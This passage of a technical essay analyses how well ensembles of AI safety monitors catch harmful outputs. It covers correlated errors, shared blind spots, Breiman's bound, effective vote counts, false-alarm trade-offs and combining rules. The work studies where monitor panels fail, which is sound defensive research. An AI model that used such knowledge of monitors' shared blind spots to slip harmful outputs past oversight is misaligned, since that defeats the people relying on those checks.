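The same pairing gives a numerical bound. The squares of the two shares add up to at least one half, so the ensemble's error is at most twice the chance that two independently drawn members both err. This limit is half the joint-error bound. For monitors with a 10% error rate and a ρ of 0.3, it is 7.4%, which does guarantee an improvement. At the same error rate, the guarantee holds for any ρ below 0.44.

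The condition held in all of Theisen and colleagues' tests, which covered neural networks and random forests on images, text and other data. It may not hold for a panel of safety monitors, because a group of outputs that slightly more than half of the monitors miss can be enough to break it. In the running example, 60% of monitors err on the hard outputs, and there are no outputs with a narrow correct majority to offset these. Assuming competence there would guarantee an error rate of at most 9%, twice the joint error rate, but a very large ensemble errs on 10% of outputs.

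Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, measure how bad the distribution of votes actually is by dividing the majority's error by the joint error rate. They call this ratio polarization. It can be as high as 4 in general, but it is at most 2 for competent ensembles and is about 2.2 in the running example. In their image recognition experiments, it was usually no more than about 4/3 for networks that classified all their training examples correctly. They conjecture that this holds generally for such networks if they are trained independently.

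If monitors with a joint error rate of 3.7% had a polarization of 4/3, their majority would err on about 4.9% of outputs. But calculating polarization requires the majority's own error, so a value of 4/3 is useful for forecasting only if it carries over from similar ensembles, and language-model judges differ a lot from the image classifiers in these experiments. Kim and colleagues also warn that their bound for finite ensembles, though lower than earlier ones, is still too loose to estimate the error.

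### A guarantee is not a cap

An ensemble can perform well even when Breiman's bound is high, as two populations of monitors illustrate. In both, the average monitor errs on 10% of outputs and ρ is 0.3, so the bound is 16.9%.

In the first population, errors occur on only 27% of the outputs, and 37% of the monitors err on each of those. The monitors' errors are concentrated on the same outputs, but a majority of the whole population is always right.

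In the second population, just over half of the monitors err on each of about 14% of the outputs, and about 3% of them err on each of the rest. The majority therefore errs on about 14% of outputs, which is more than the average monitor does. This population has the same average accuracy and correlation as the first, but the majority's error has risen from zero to almost the C-bound.

If the monitors are identical and each errs on the same 10% of outputs, ρ is 1 and Breiman's bound is 56%. The majority also errs on exactly 10%, so voting gains nothing. The bound doesn't show this, because it only guarantees that the majority's error is at most 56%.

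Breiman's bound is an upper bound on error, so it shows that low correlation and enough strength together are sufficient for low error, but not that high correlation prevents low error. Establishing a limit on how much voting can help requires a lower bound on the ensemble's error.

Theisen and colleagues supply one that uses disagreement. Whenever a member is wrong and the majority is right, that member disagrees with the majority. On average, members disagree with the majority no more often than they disagree with each other. Voting can therefore reduce the error by at most the disagreement rate:

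ensemble error ≥ average error − disagreement

For two classes and members with the same error rate e, the disagreement rate is 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ). With an error rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.3, the disagreement rate is 12.6%. Voting can't remove more than the original 10% error, so this limit doesn't restrict the improvement. With a ρ of 0.6, the disagreement rate is 7.2%, so the majority must be wrong on at least 2.8% of outputs.

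A very high correlation limits what voting can achieve, but this follows from the lower limit, not from Breiman's bound. At more moderate values, the same correlation can come from many outputs that divide the monitors or from a few that nearly all of them miss. The outputs that most monitors miss cap the gain from a majority vote.

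## What limits the gain from adding monitors

The gain from an extra monitor depends on which harmful outputs the existing monitors miss and how many other monitors would also miss them. For a harmful output, let θ be the share of a population of monitors that would miss it. An output with θ = 0.05 gets past one monitor in twenty, and an output with θ = 1 gets past all of them. The average of θ over all harmful outputs is the average monitor's miss rate, p. Outputs in this section are harmful unless stated otherwise, so ρ here is the correlation between monitors' misses.

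### Why separately built monitors miss the same outputs

The idea behind θ comes from software engineering. For critical systems such as flight control, engineers proposed that several teams write the same program separately, and that the system run every version and use the majority's output. Reliability estimates often assumed that the versions would fail independently, roughly as hardware components do when they wear out. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this assumption is almost always wrong, even if the teams never communicate.

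Their argument carries over directly to monitors, and it generalises the earlier example of ordinary and hard outputs. Two monitors drawn independently from the population both miss a given output with probability θ². Averaging over all outputs gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The joint miss rate of two monitors exceeds p², the rate expected if their misses were independent, by the variance of θ. This variance is zero only if practically every output is equally hard to catch.

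Comparing this with the earlier formula for the joint miss rate shows that

ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

For monitors drawn independently from one population, the error correlation ρ measures only how much θ varies between outputs. With a 10% miss rate and ρ = 0.3, the variance of θ is 0.027.

A low miss rate p is no evidence of independence, because the variance can be large compared with p² even when p is tiny. The result describes an average over many draws, so two particular monitors may, by chance, miss entirely different outputs.

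### What a very large panel still misses

Let θ be the probability that a monitor drawn at random from the population misses a given harmful output. Then n independently drawn monitors all miss it with probability θⁿ, so the any-flag rule misses a share E[θⁿ] of harmful outputs. As n grows, θⁿ shrinks to zero unless θ = 1, so the miss rate approaches the share of harmful outputs that every monitor in the population misses.

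Under the majority rule, the share of monitors that miss an output approaches θ as the panel grows. A very large panel therefore misses the outputs with θ above one half, and half of any outputs with θ exactly one half. Under the all-flag rule, it misses every output with θ above zero, because at least one monitor will let the output pass.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they assumed distributions for it. In one, the average program version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, no version fails on about 99% of inputs, and θ never exceeds 0.1. A majority of five versions then fails about a hundred times less often than a single version. If the versions failed independently, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five under independence. Enough versions can still reach any target, because θ stays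 well below one half.

A few inputs on which more than half of the versions fail (θ above one half) can limit or reverse the gain from adding versions. In one example, the majority's failure rate never falls below 5 in a million, however many versions vote. In another, seven versions do best, and adding more makes the system slightly worse. If 60% of versions fail on certain inputs and none fail on the others, a single version does better than any majority-vote panel.

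Eckhardt and Lee also proved that a majority does at least as well, on average, as a single version if values of θ at any given distance above one half are no more common than values at the same distance below it. The competence condition of Theisen and colleagues is similar, but it compares all values up to a given distance from one half instead of comparing each distance separately.

### The variance floor and the effective number of votes

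Discussions of correlated judges often use a different limit, which concerns averages. Suppose n monitors each produce a score with variance σ², and the scores of any two monitors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, which add up to nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

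This is σ² times the corrected correlation for a fixed panel, so it falls towards ρσ² as the panel grows but can't go below it.

The average of n independent scores would have a variance of σ²/n. The correlated panel's average therefore varies as much as an average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. This is the effective number of votes. It approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows, which is 3.3 when ρ is 0.3.

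The formula comes from survey research, and people often name it after the statistician Leslie Kish. Interviewers save travel by questioning several people in the same area, but neighbours tend to give similar answers. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, Groves and Krotki, 1975) gives an example in which interviewers question 50 people in each area and answers within an area have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 5.9 times what a simple random sample of the same size would give, so 50 interviews in one area are worth about 8.5 independent ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no votes, whose variance is p(1 − p).

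Kohli tested nine model judges on MNLI and found an average error correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Groups of five of these judges already averaged 1.96 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping, with a correlation of 0.36.

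The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance as the panel's, but those judges would not necessarily match the panel in other ways. If Kohli's nine judges, with their average error rate of 32%, were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, all of them would be wrong together on about 8.6% of items. All nine were actually wrong on 5.1%, or 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to fail together on fewer than one. The effective number is also a poor guide to whether voting helps. The two panels had similar effective numbers, but the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed every one of its judges, while Kohli's panel did not clearly beat its best judge on any test.

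The effective number of monitors also depends on what one measures. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label items from three language tasks for which many human labels were available. They first calculated how many randomly drawn human labels per item would match the overall human distribution as closely as the models' labels did, and got 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 for the three tasks. When they instead compared how varied the models' departures from the human distribution were, the same labels counted as 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5 human draws. Kish's formula, applied to right-or-wrong errors, gave about two in every task. They extrapolated that an unlimited supply of similar judges would raise the first set of figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

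### The same correlation with different blind spots

Two large panels can have the same variance floor and the same effective number of votes but miss different shares of harmful outputs. This can be illustrated with four populations of monitors. In each, the average monitor misses 10% of harmful outputs, ρ is 0.3, and the chance that two randomly drawn monitors both miss a harmful output is 3.7%.

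In the *no blind spot* population, 37% of monitors miss each of 27% of the outputs, and every monitor catches the rest. In the *blind spot* population, every monitor misses the same 3.2% of outputs, and 7% of monitors miss each of the others. In the *near-even split* population, just over half of the monitors miss each of 14.4% of the outputs, and 3.25% miss each of the rest. (The first and third of these distributions appeared earlier, for errors instead of misses.) In the *smooth* population, θ follows a beta distribution, one of a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Most outputs have a θ near zero, and progressively fewer have higher values.

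| Population | Any-flag, 3 monitors | Any-flag, 10 monitors | Any-flag, limit | Majority, 3 monitors | Majority, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blind spot | 1.4% | 0.001% | 0% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Blind spot | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| Near-even split | 1.8% | 0.01% | 0% | 7.5% | 14.4% |
| Smooth (beta) | 1.9% | 0.21% | 0% | 7.3% | 4.5% |

The table gives the share of harmful outputs that each ensemble misses. Testing monitors in pairs would not distinguish the four populations, but with ten monitors under the any-flag rule, the miss rate in the blind spot population is about 2,500 times that in the population without one. If an effective number of 3.3 votes meant that a very large panel behaved like 3.3 independent monitors, the whole panel would miss about 0.05% of harmful outputs. That figure is too high for three of the populations and far too low for the fourth.

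Small panels can also give the wrong impression of large ones. With three monitors, the majority does worst in the population without a blind spot, where it misses 8.4%. In that population, its miss rate falls to 5.0% with eleven monitors and 0.1% with 101. In the near-even split population, the miss rate would rise to 14.4% only with an enormous panel, because if 51% of monitors miss an output, a majority of 101 monitors still has about a 42% chance of catching it.

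In the smooth population, the joint miss rate under the any-flag rule falls toward zero as monitors are added, but slowly. It is 3.7% with two monitors, 0.21% with ten and about 0.002% with a hundred. Each new monitor catches a smaller fraction of the outputs that earlier monitors missed, because those outputs are increasingly the hard ones. The second monitor misses 37% of what the first missed, and the tenth misses 81% of what the first nine missed.

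Correlation does put a ceiling on the blind spot. An output with θ = 1 lies 1 − p above the average of θ. The one-sided argument behind the C-bound therefore limits the share of such outputs to Var(θ)/(Var(θ) + (1 − p)²), which simplifies to

blind spot ≤ ρp / (1 − p + ρp)

With a 10% miss rate and a ρ of 0.3, the limit is 3.2%, equal to the blind spot in the table. But the blind spot can also be zero for any ρ below 1, so a measured correlation can rule out a large blind spot in the population but can't show that one exists.

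### A model based on shared difficulty

To forecast a large panel's error from pairwise data, one has to assume something about the shape of θ's distribution. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a Gaussian copula, which builds correlated errors out of normally distributed variables. Applied to monitors, it gives each one a hidden score for each output:

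Z = √r × U + √(1 − r) × ξ

Here U measures how easy the output is to catch and is shared by all monitors, while ξ is noise specific to one monitor. Both follow the standard normal distribution. A monitor misses the output if its hidden score Z falls below a threshold set to give the right miss rate. The latent correlation r is the correlation between two monitors' hidden scores.

For a given U, the monitors err independently, so U determines θ. More than half of the monitors miss the output when U is below Φ⁻¹(p)/√r, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The majority's miss rate therefore approaches

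Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√r)

as the panel grows. The latent correlation r is not the error correlation ρ, and it is usually higher. With a 10% miss rate, a ρ of 0.3 corresponds to an r of about 0.57, which gives a floor of 4.5%, the same as in the smooth population. Someone who mistakenly put 0.3 into the formula would get 1.0%.

Turkmen and colleagues prove that no rule based on the votes alone can have a lower overall error rate in the limit. Their proof assumes that harmful and harmless outputs are equally common and that the models err on both in the same way. A large enough any-flag panel can still catch almost every harmful output, because θ is never exactly 1 in this model, but it also flags almost every harmless one.

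They tested the Gaussian model on 12 language models and 8,366 true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions. After fitting the correlations between pairs of language models, they compared how many erred together in the real data and in simulated data. The two distributions matched closely, including in the rare cases where nine or more were wrong. For that panel, pairwise correlations and a Gaussian assumption were enough to describe how errors coincided.

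### Why pairwise correlations cannot settle the question

A good fit for one panel does not guarantee a good fit for others, because pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more members all fail. Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* with an example of two three-member panels, which also applies to monitors. In both panels, each monitor misses half of the harmful outputs and any two monitors miss the same quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero.

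| Monitors that miss the output | Share of outputs, panel A | Share of outputs, panel B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| One | 0% | 75% |
| Two | 75% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 25% |

Under the any-flag rule, panel A misses nothing and panel B misses 25%. Under the majority rule, panel A misses 75% and panel B misses 25%. If the three monitors were fully independent, they would miss 12.5% under the any-flag rule and 50% under the majority rule. Every statistic that involves only one or two monitors is the same for both panels, so any formula based only on such statistics gives the same result for both. Chen extends the example to larger panels by adding independent members.

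The share of questions that every member gets wrong, β, also limits what combining them can achieve. Suppose a system always returns an answer that one of its member models gave. It might take a vote, send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, or start with a cheap model and move on to an expensive one when the cheap one's answer seems unreliable. Any such system fails on the questions that every member gets wrong, so its accuracy is at most 1 − β, and its gain over the best single member is at most that member's error rate minus β.

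No rule for combining monitors' verdicts can bring the miss rate below the joint miss rate, the rate at which every monitor misses. Flagging an output whenever any monitor flags it reaches that limit. Rules that combine scores can sometimes do better. Suppose two monitors each flag at a score of 0.5 and both give an output 0.45. Neither monitor flags the output, but an ensemble that flags whenever the average exceeds 0.4 does. This in effect lowers the monitors' thresholds, which usually causes more false alarms.

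Systems can also fall well short of the ceiling. On a mix of standard benchmarks, Chen found that 15 models left room for a gain of 4.4 percentage points over the best one, but methods that learned which model to ask captured almost none of it. Chen also formed every possible trio from the 15 models. The majority was on average 2 points less accurate than the trio's best member on the standard benchmarks, and 10 points less accurate on a harder one. Weaker members often outvoted the strongest. Diversity helped somewhat among models of similar accuracy. Three different models (error correlation 0.42) beat three answers from the same model (0.80) by an average of 2.7 points.

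### How often 67 models all failed

Chen's largest test used 67 language models from 21 providers and competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. On the 330 problems for which all the models had gradable answers, the best model was right 83.6% of the time. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), so the ceiling on accuracy was 94.8%.

To see whether pairwise correlations could have predicted this, Chen fitted a Gaussian copula with a separate latent correlation for each pair of models. It predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3% of problems, less than half the observed rate. A simpler version with a single average correlation of 0.78 predicted 2.1%, and a different kind of copula that makes extreme joint failures more likely predicted 2.6%.

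The ordinary correlation between the models' right-or-wrong errors averaged 0.53. Treating that figure as the latent correlation gives a prediction of only 0.16%, which makes the observed rate look 32 times too high. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

One explanation for the remaining gap is that no model in the pool could solve certain problems. Chen models this by assuming that all members fail on a fixed share of questions and err independently on the rest. The blind spot population in the earlier table has the same structure. As the panel grows, its joint failure rate levels off at that share, while a Gaussian copula with the same pairwise correlation predicts that the rate falls to zero. The gap should therefore widen with panel size, and it did. The prediction from a single average correlation was right by construction for pairs of models, but for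 the full pool the observed rate was about 2.5 times as high as predicted.

The evidence for a gap is reasonably good, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The evidence comes from 17 problems, and the 90% interval for the factor of 2.5 runs from 1.7 to 3.4. The pairwise correlations were also not quite consistent with any Gaussian model. Adjusting them to the nearest consistent set lowered their average from 0.78 to 0.74, which probably makes the gap between 2.3% and 5.2% look somewhat too large. Errors in an answer key could also make every model appear to fail the same problem.

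Chen found similar gaps on two other sets of problems. On a harder set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed the same 13 of 298. On 63 difficult programming problems, all 18 models failed the same five, 1.7 times the rate predicted from the full set of pairwise correlations. Chen had kept only programming problems whose reference solution passed the grader, so faulty grading is a less likely explanation for those shared failures.

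The result was different for multiple-choice questions. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of the 52 models chose the right answer. Chen then removed the answer options and put the same questions to 18 models, with a panel of model judges grading the replies. All 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions that had a complete set of graded answers. That count fell to 3 when one favourable judge was enough to pass an answer, and rose to 19 when the judges had to be unanimous. With answer options, some member of a large pool is likely to guess correctly even if none knows the answer.

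This helps to reconcile Chen's results with those of Turkmen and colleagues, who used true-or-false statements and only 12 models. Guessing makes it rare for every model to get the same statement wrong, and a Gaussian copula has less room for error with a small panel. Monitors also choose between two options, but a monitor that notices nothing suspicious lets the output pass instead of guessing, as does every other monitor with the same blind spot. Their shared failures may therefore be more like those on Chen's open-ended problems than those on true-or-false statements. This is a conjecture, because neither study tested safety monitors.

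### Mixing two kinds of monitor

All these limits apply to monitors drawn from a single population. A later extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model, by Littlewood and Miller, covers programs developed by different methods. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, summarise it. For monitors, suppose that θ_A is the share of text classifiers that miss an output and θ_B is the share of activation probes that miss it. A randomly drawn classifier and a randomly drawn probe both miss an output with probability

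P(both miss) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The added term is a variance when both monitors come from the same population, so it cannot be negative. If one is a classifier and the other a probe, the term is a covariance, which is negative if outputs that are hard for classifiers tend to be easy for probes. The two monitors then miss the same output less often than they would if their misses were independent.

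In the population without a blind spot, 27% of the outputs are hard, and 37% of monitors miss each of them. If classifiers and probes each form such a population and the same outputs are hard for both, a classifier and a probe both miss 3.7% of all outputs, and mixing the kinds gains nothing. If the two sets of hard outputs don't overlap, the classifier and the probe never miss the same output. Popov and Littlewood think a negative covariance between the failure rates of two methods is unlikely for software, but even with a small positive covariance, two versions built by different methods improve on two built by the same method.

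Under the any-flag rule, a large panel's miss rate depends on how much its monitors' blind spots overlap. If every text classifier misses the same 3.2% of harmful outputs, adding a hundred more text classifiers won't catch any of them. Adding one probe that misses 30% of harmful outputs, three times as many as the average classifier, would reduce the share that every monitor misses to about 1%, provided that the probe does no worse on the classifiers' blind spot than on other harmful outputs.

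## Rare harms, false alarms and the choice of combining rule

Breiman's bound counts a missed harmful output and a false alarm equally. When harm is rare, nearly all errors are false alarms, so a low bound on total error is weak evidence of how many harmful outputs get through.

Suppose a population of monitors reads a million outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The average monitor misses 40% of the harmful outputs and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, so it makes about 40 misses and 1,000 false alarms. The population's strength is 0.998, and with a ρ of 0.3 the bound allows the majority vote about 1,250 errors. The majority vote could therefore miss all 100 harmful outputs and still be far below the bound. The cruder bound of twice the average error, applied to misses alone, gives a better limit here of at most 80 misses.

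A monitor that never flags anything makes 100 errors, a tenth as many as the working monitor. In a panel of such monitors ρ is 1, because they all err on the same outputs, yet the bound is only about 400 errors. An operator who picked the panel with the lowest bound would therefore pick the one that never flags anything.

The overall correlation is also a poor guide. Two monitors share 16 misses on average if their misses are independent, and 40 if their misses are identical. Those 24 extra shared misses raise the overall ρ by only about 0.02, because most of the errors are false alarms.

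Testing on a sample that is half harmful doesn't solve the problem, because it creates correlation of its own. Two monitors with these error rates, whose errors are independent within each class, have an error correlation of about 0.25 on such a sample, since both monitors make errors much more often on harmful outputs.

Rarity also lowers the share of flags that are correct. In the million outputs, one monitor flags 60 harmful and 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 6% of its flags are correct. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that detects break-ins to computer networks. He assumed a small site with a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record must have a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms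 to be real. Lowering the catch rate to 70% reduces that share only from 66% to 58%, so the false-alarm rate matters far more. Axelsson also cited studies of industrial plant operators, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false.

### The bound for harmful outputs alone

Breiman's proof works for any collection of outputs, so an operator can apply it to the harmful ones by themselves. With ρ as the correlation between misses, the bound becomes

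majority's miss rate ≤ ρ(1 − s²)/s², with s = 1 − 2 × average miss rate

| Average miss rate | Strength on harmful outputs | Bound on the majority's miss rate if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 7.0% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 16.9% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 53% |
| 30% | 0.40 | 158% |
| 40% | 0.20 | 720% |

The monitors with a 40% miss rate looked nearly perfect on overall accuracy, but their bound is now 720%, which is uninformative because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. At this ρ, the bound drops below 100% only when the average miss rate is under about 26%. The theorem also requires positive strength, so it applies only if the average monitor catches more than half of the harmful outputs. For a fixed panel, ρ again needs the correction for drawing the same monitor twice. With three monitors and a 10% miss rate, this correction raises the bound from 16.9% to 30%.

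The same calculation for harmless outputs uses the false-alarm rate. With a rate of 0.1% and a ρ of 0.3, the bound is 0.12%, or about 1,200 false alarms in the million outputs. This bound is informative, but false alarms are less worrying than missed harms.

Some monitors with strict thresholds lack the positive strength that Breiman's bound requires. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. When they allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. On high-stakes conversations, the probe's strength is therefore −0.14 and the language model's is 0.10. At a ρ of 0.3, a strength of 0.10 gives a bound of almost 3,000%.

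Looser thresholds lower the miss rate enough for the bound to be useful, but they also cause more false alarms. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models, which are language models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. The most balanced model on final responses, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of the unsafe responses and flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. At those rates it would catch 89 of the 100 harmful outputs in the example and flag about 148,000 harmless ones. Everyday traffic is probably easier to classify than this benchmark, where many prompts were written as attacks, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold to reach 0.1%.

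### What correlation does under each rule

Because Breiman's theorem covers only the majority rule, an operator who uses another rule needs to measure different quantities.

| Rule | What to measure for misses | What to measure for false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Strength and ρ on harmful outputs, for the bound | Strength and ρ on harmless outputs, for the bound |
| Any-flag | Harmful outputs that every monitor misses | Harmless outputs that at least one monitor flags |
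| All-flag | Harmful outputs that at least one monitor misses | Harmless outputs that every monitor flags |
| Averaged score | Harmful outputs whose average score is below the threshold | Harmless outputs whose average score is above it |
| Two-stage screening | Harmful outputs that the first monitor misses, plus those that it flags and the second misses | Harmless outputs that both monitors flag |

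Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful outputs and flag 1% of harmless ones. The correlation between their misses can differ from the correlation between their false alarms, but in this example both are 0.3. The earlier formula for the joint miss rate also works for the joint false alarm rate.

| | Errors independent | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flag, misses | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| All-flag, misses | 19.0% | 16.3% |
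| Any-flag, false alarms | 1.99% | 1.69% |
| All-flag, false alarms | 0.01% | 0.31% |

Correlated misses raise the any-flag rule's miss rate and lower the all-flag rule's by the same amount, because the two rates always add up to 20%, the sum of the monitors' individual miss rates. Correlated false alarms have the opposite effect on the two rules' false alarm rates. The best second monitor under the any-flag rule would therefore miss different harmful outputs from the first but raise false alarms on the same harmless ones, while the best one under the all-flag rule would do the opposite.

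Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often monitors that check an AI agent's actions before they run miss the same action. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that they should have blocked. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. If the system had required both judges to flag an action before blocking it, it would have missed 15.8%, less than the 19.9% expected with independent misses.

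With three monitors, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the ensemble's miss rate, but they do limit its range. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful outputs, and both monitors in any pair miss 3.7%. The majority rule then misses between 3.7% and 11.1%, depending on how many outputs all three miss. With independent monitors it would miss 2.8%, so correlation at this level always hurts the majority rule and can make it worse than a single monitor. The all-flag rule, which flags an output only when all three monitors do, misses between 18.9% and 22.6%, compared with 27.1% for independent monitors.

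*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends combining monitors with "or" when their misses don't overlap and with "and" when their false alarms don't. The test behind this advice paired a monitor that reads a language model's internal features with a hand-written sentence parser. On unfamiliar text, the feature monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to as much as 4%, while the pair combined with "and" had no false alarms and still caught everything. This is weak evidence about overlap because the parser never raised a false alarm, so no pair that required its agreement could have raised one either.

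These calculations assume that both monitors read the same text. Some safeguards change the text, for example by adding an instruction to the prompt or scrambling some characters, so later safeguards read something different. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured seven safeguards separately and calculated that together they would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%. They had set the threshold of each adjustable safeguard to block 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions, but these thresholds did not give the same false-alarm rate on the harmless prompts.

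### Keeping false alarms fixed

Comparing a pair of monitors with a single one at unchanged thresholds can make the pair look better than it is, because under the any-flag rule the pair also raises more false alarms. The comparison can also make the pair look bad. Daugman, in *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, considers two independent identity checks. The strong one errs once in 1,000 attempts, for impostors and genuine users alike, and the weak one errs once in 100. Over 100,000 attempts by impostors and 100,000 by genuine users, the strong check alone makes 200 errors. Accepting people who pass either check produces 1,100 errors, and so does requiring both. Adding the weak check can help only if its operator first adjusts it to make far fewer of the errors that accumulate under the chosen rule, which are false acceptances when either check is enough and false rejections when both are required.

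It is natural to compare ensembles of monitors at a fixed total false-alarm rate. Under the any-flag rule, this total is at most the sum of the individual rates, whether or not the monitors are independent. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses this fact, known as the union bound, to divide a permitted false-alarm probability among monitors that read the same observations. An operator who allows 1% in total can give each of two monitors 0.5%. Each monitor then needs a stricter threshold than it would at 1%, so it misses more harms.

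Suppose that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, monitor A misses 10% of harmful outputs and monitor B misses 40%. Suppose also that each monitor's scores follow a bell curve on harmless outputs and the same curve, shifted upwards, on harmful ones.

| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1% | 10.0% |
| B alone | 1% | 40.0% |
| A, stricter | 0.5% | 15.1% |
| B, stricter | 0.5% | 49.8% |
| Either flags, misses independent | at most 1% | 7.5% |
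| Either flags, misses correlated at 0.3 | at most 1% | 12.9% |

Adding B helps if the two monitors' misses are independent, but any correlation above about 0.14 between their misses makes the pair worse than A alone. At a correlation of 0.3, adding B lowers the detection rate from 90% to 87%. If the false alarms overlap as well, the thresholds can be slightly looser. A correlation of 0.3 between false alarms would let each monitor flag 0.59% of harmless outputs, but the pair would still miss 11.7% of harmful ones.

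In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven monitors that read users' requests, four of them text classifiers and three that use the protected model's activations. The test used 344 harmful requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them. Adding a second classifier, WildGuard, at its own 1% threshold reduced the misses to 108 but raised the false-alarm rate to 1.8%. Loosening gpt-oss-safeguard alone to that rate reduced its misses to 116, so most of the apparent gain came from allowing more false alarms.

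When Karne held each pair to 1% in total, none of the 21 pairs beat the best single monitor, which missed 153 requests. The best pair missed 163, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Overlapping misses only partly explain this. Karne also calculated how many requests each pair would have missed at the stricter thresholds if the two monitors' misses had been independent. Only one pair would have beaten the best single monitor, with 149 misses. For the other 20, the stricter thresholds would still have added more misses than an independent second monitor could have prevented.

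This result has two caveats. The best pair's 163 has a 95% interval of 145 to 180, so a small improvement remains possible. Karne also gave both monitors in a pair the same individual false-alarm rate, which is a poor division when one is much weaker. An operator could instead give most of the false-alarm allowance to the stronger monitor. With the best division, a pair can't do worse than its better member, because the operator could give that member the whole allowance, but this doesn't show that the pair would do much better.

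### Averaging the scores

An average of scores can catch outputs that neither monitor flags alone, as in the earlier example of two scores of 0.45. Suppose two monitors in the bell-curve model are as good as A and have independent scores, and the thresholds are set so that every rule has a 1% false-alarm rate. The any-flag rule then misses 2.3% of harmful outputs, the all-flag rule 2.0% and the average 0.3%. Most of the difference between the any-flag and all-flag rules at fixed thresholds disappears once both have the same false-alarm rate. Correlation reduces the benefit of averaging. The average misses 1.6% if the scores have a correlation of 0.3 within each class and 4.4% if the correlation is 0.6. At a correlation of 1 it misses 10%, the same as one monitor.

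Without the bell curves, the one-sided argument behind the C-bound still gives a limit. Let V be the variance of the average score over harmful outputs, and let g be the distance from its mean down to the threshold. Then

miss rate ≤ V/(V + g²)

The distance g replaces strength, and correlation enters through V, which falls towards its lower limit as the operator adds monitors. Breiman's separate theorem on averaged predictions is less useful here because it bounds the average squared error. If a risk score should be 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for harmless ones, a panel that scores every output 0 misses all the harmful ones, yet its average squared error on the million outputs is only 0.0001.

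Karne averaged each request's rank among harmless requests across the two monitors in a pair, using ranks to put their scores on a common scale. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, averaging did better than the any-flag rule for 13 of the 21 pairs, but it beat the best single monitor for only one. That pair, gpt-oss-safeguard with WildGuard, missed 133 requests instead of 153. Averaging did worse than the any-flag rule for every pair that included the weakest monitor, Llama Guard 3, because its low rankings pulled down the average. Unequal weights might reduce this problem, but choosing them would require labelled data.

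### Two-stage screening

In two-stage screening, the second monitor reads only the outputs that the first flagged, and the system acts only on those the second also flags. This produces the same verdicts as the all-flag rule.

The first threshold can be loose, as in the production system of Cunningham and colleagues. Suppose B, the weaker monitor in the earlier example, goes first and flags 20% of harmless outputs. Its miss rate falls from 40% to 4.1%. If A keeps its usual threshold, the system misses between 10% and 14.1% of harmful outputs, depending on how much the two monitors' misses overlap. A runs on only about a fifth of the traffic.

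The operator may also be able to loosen A's threshold, because a harmless output counts as a false alarm only if both monitors flag it. If their false alarms are independent, A can flag 5% of what it reads and the total false-alarm rate is still 1%. If their misses are also independent, the system misses 6.5% of harmful outputs, fewer than A would miss if it read everything at its strict threshold. But if B flags every harmless output that A would flag, A has to keep that strict threshold. Shared false alarms are the main danger for this design, as shared misses are for the any-flag rule.

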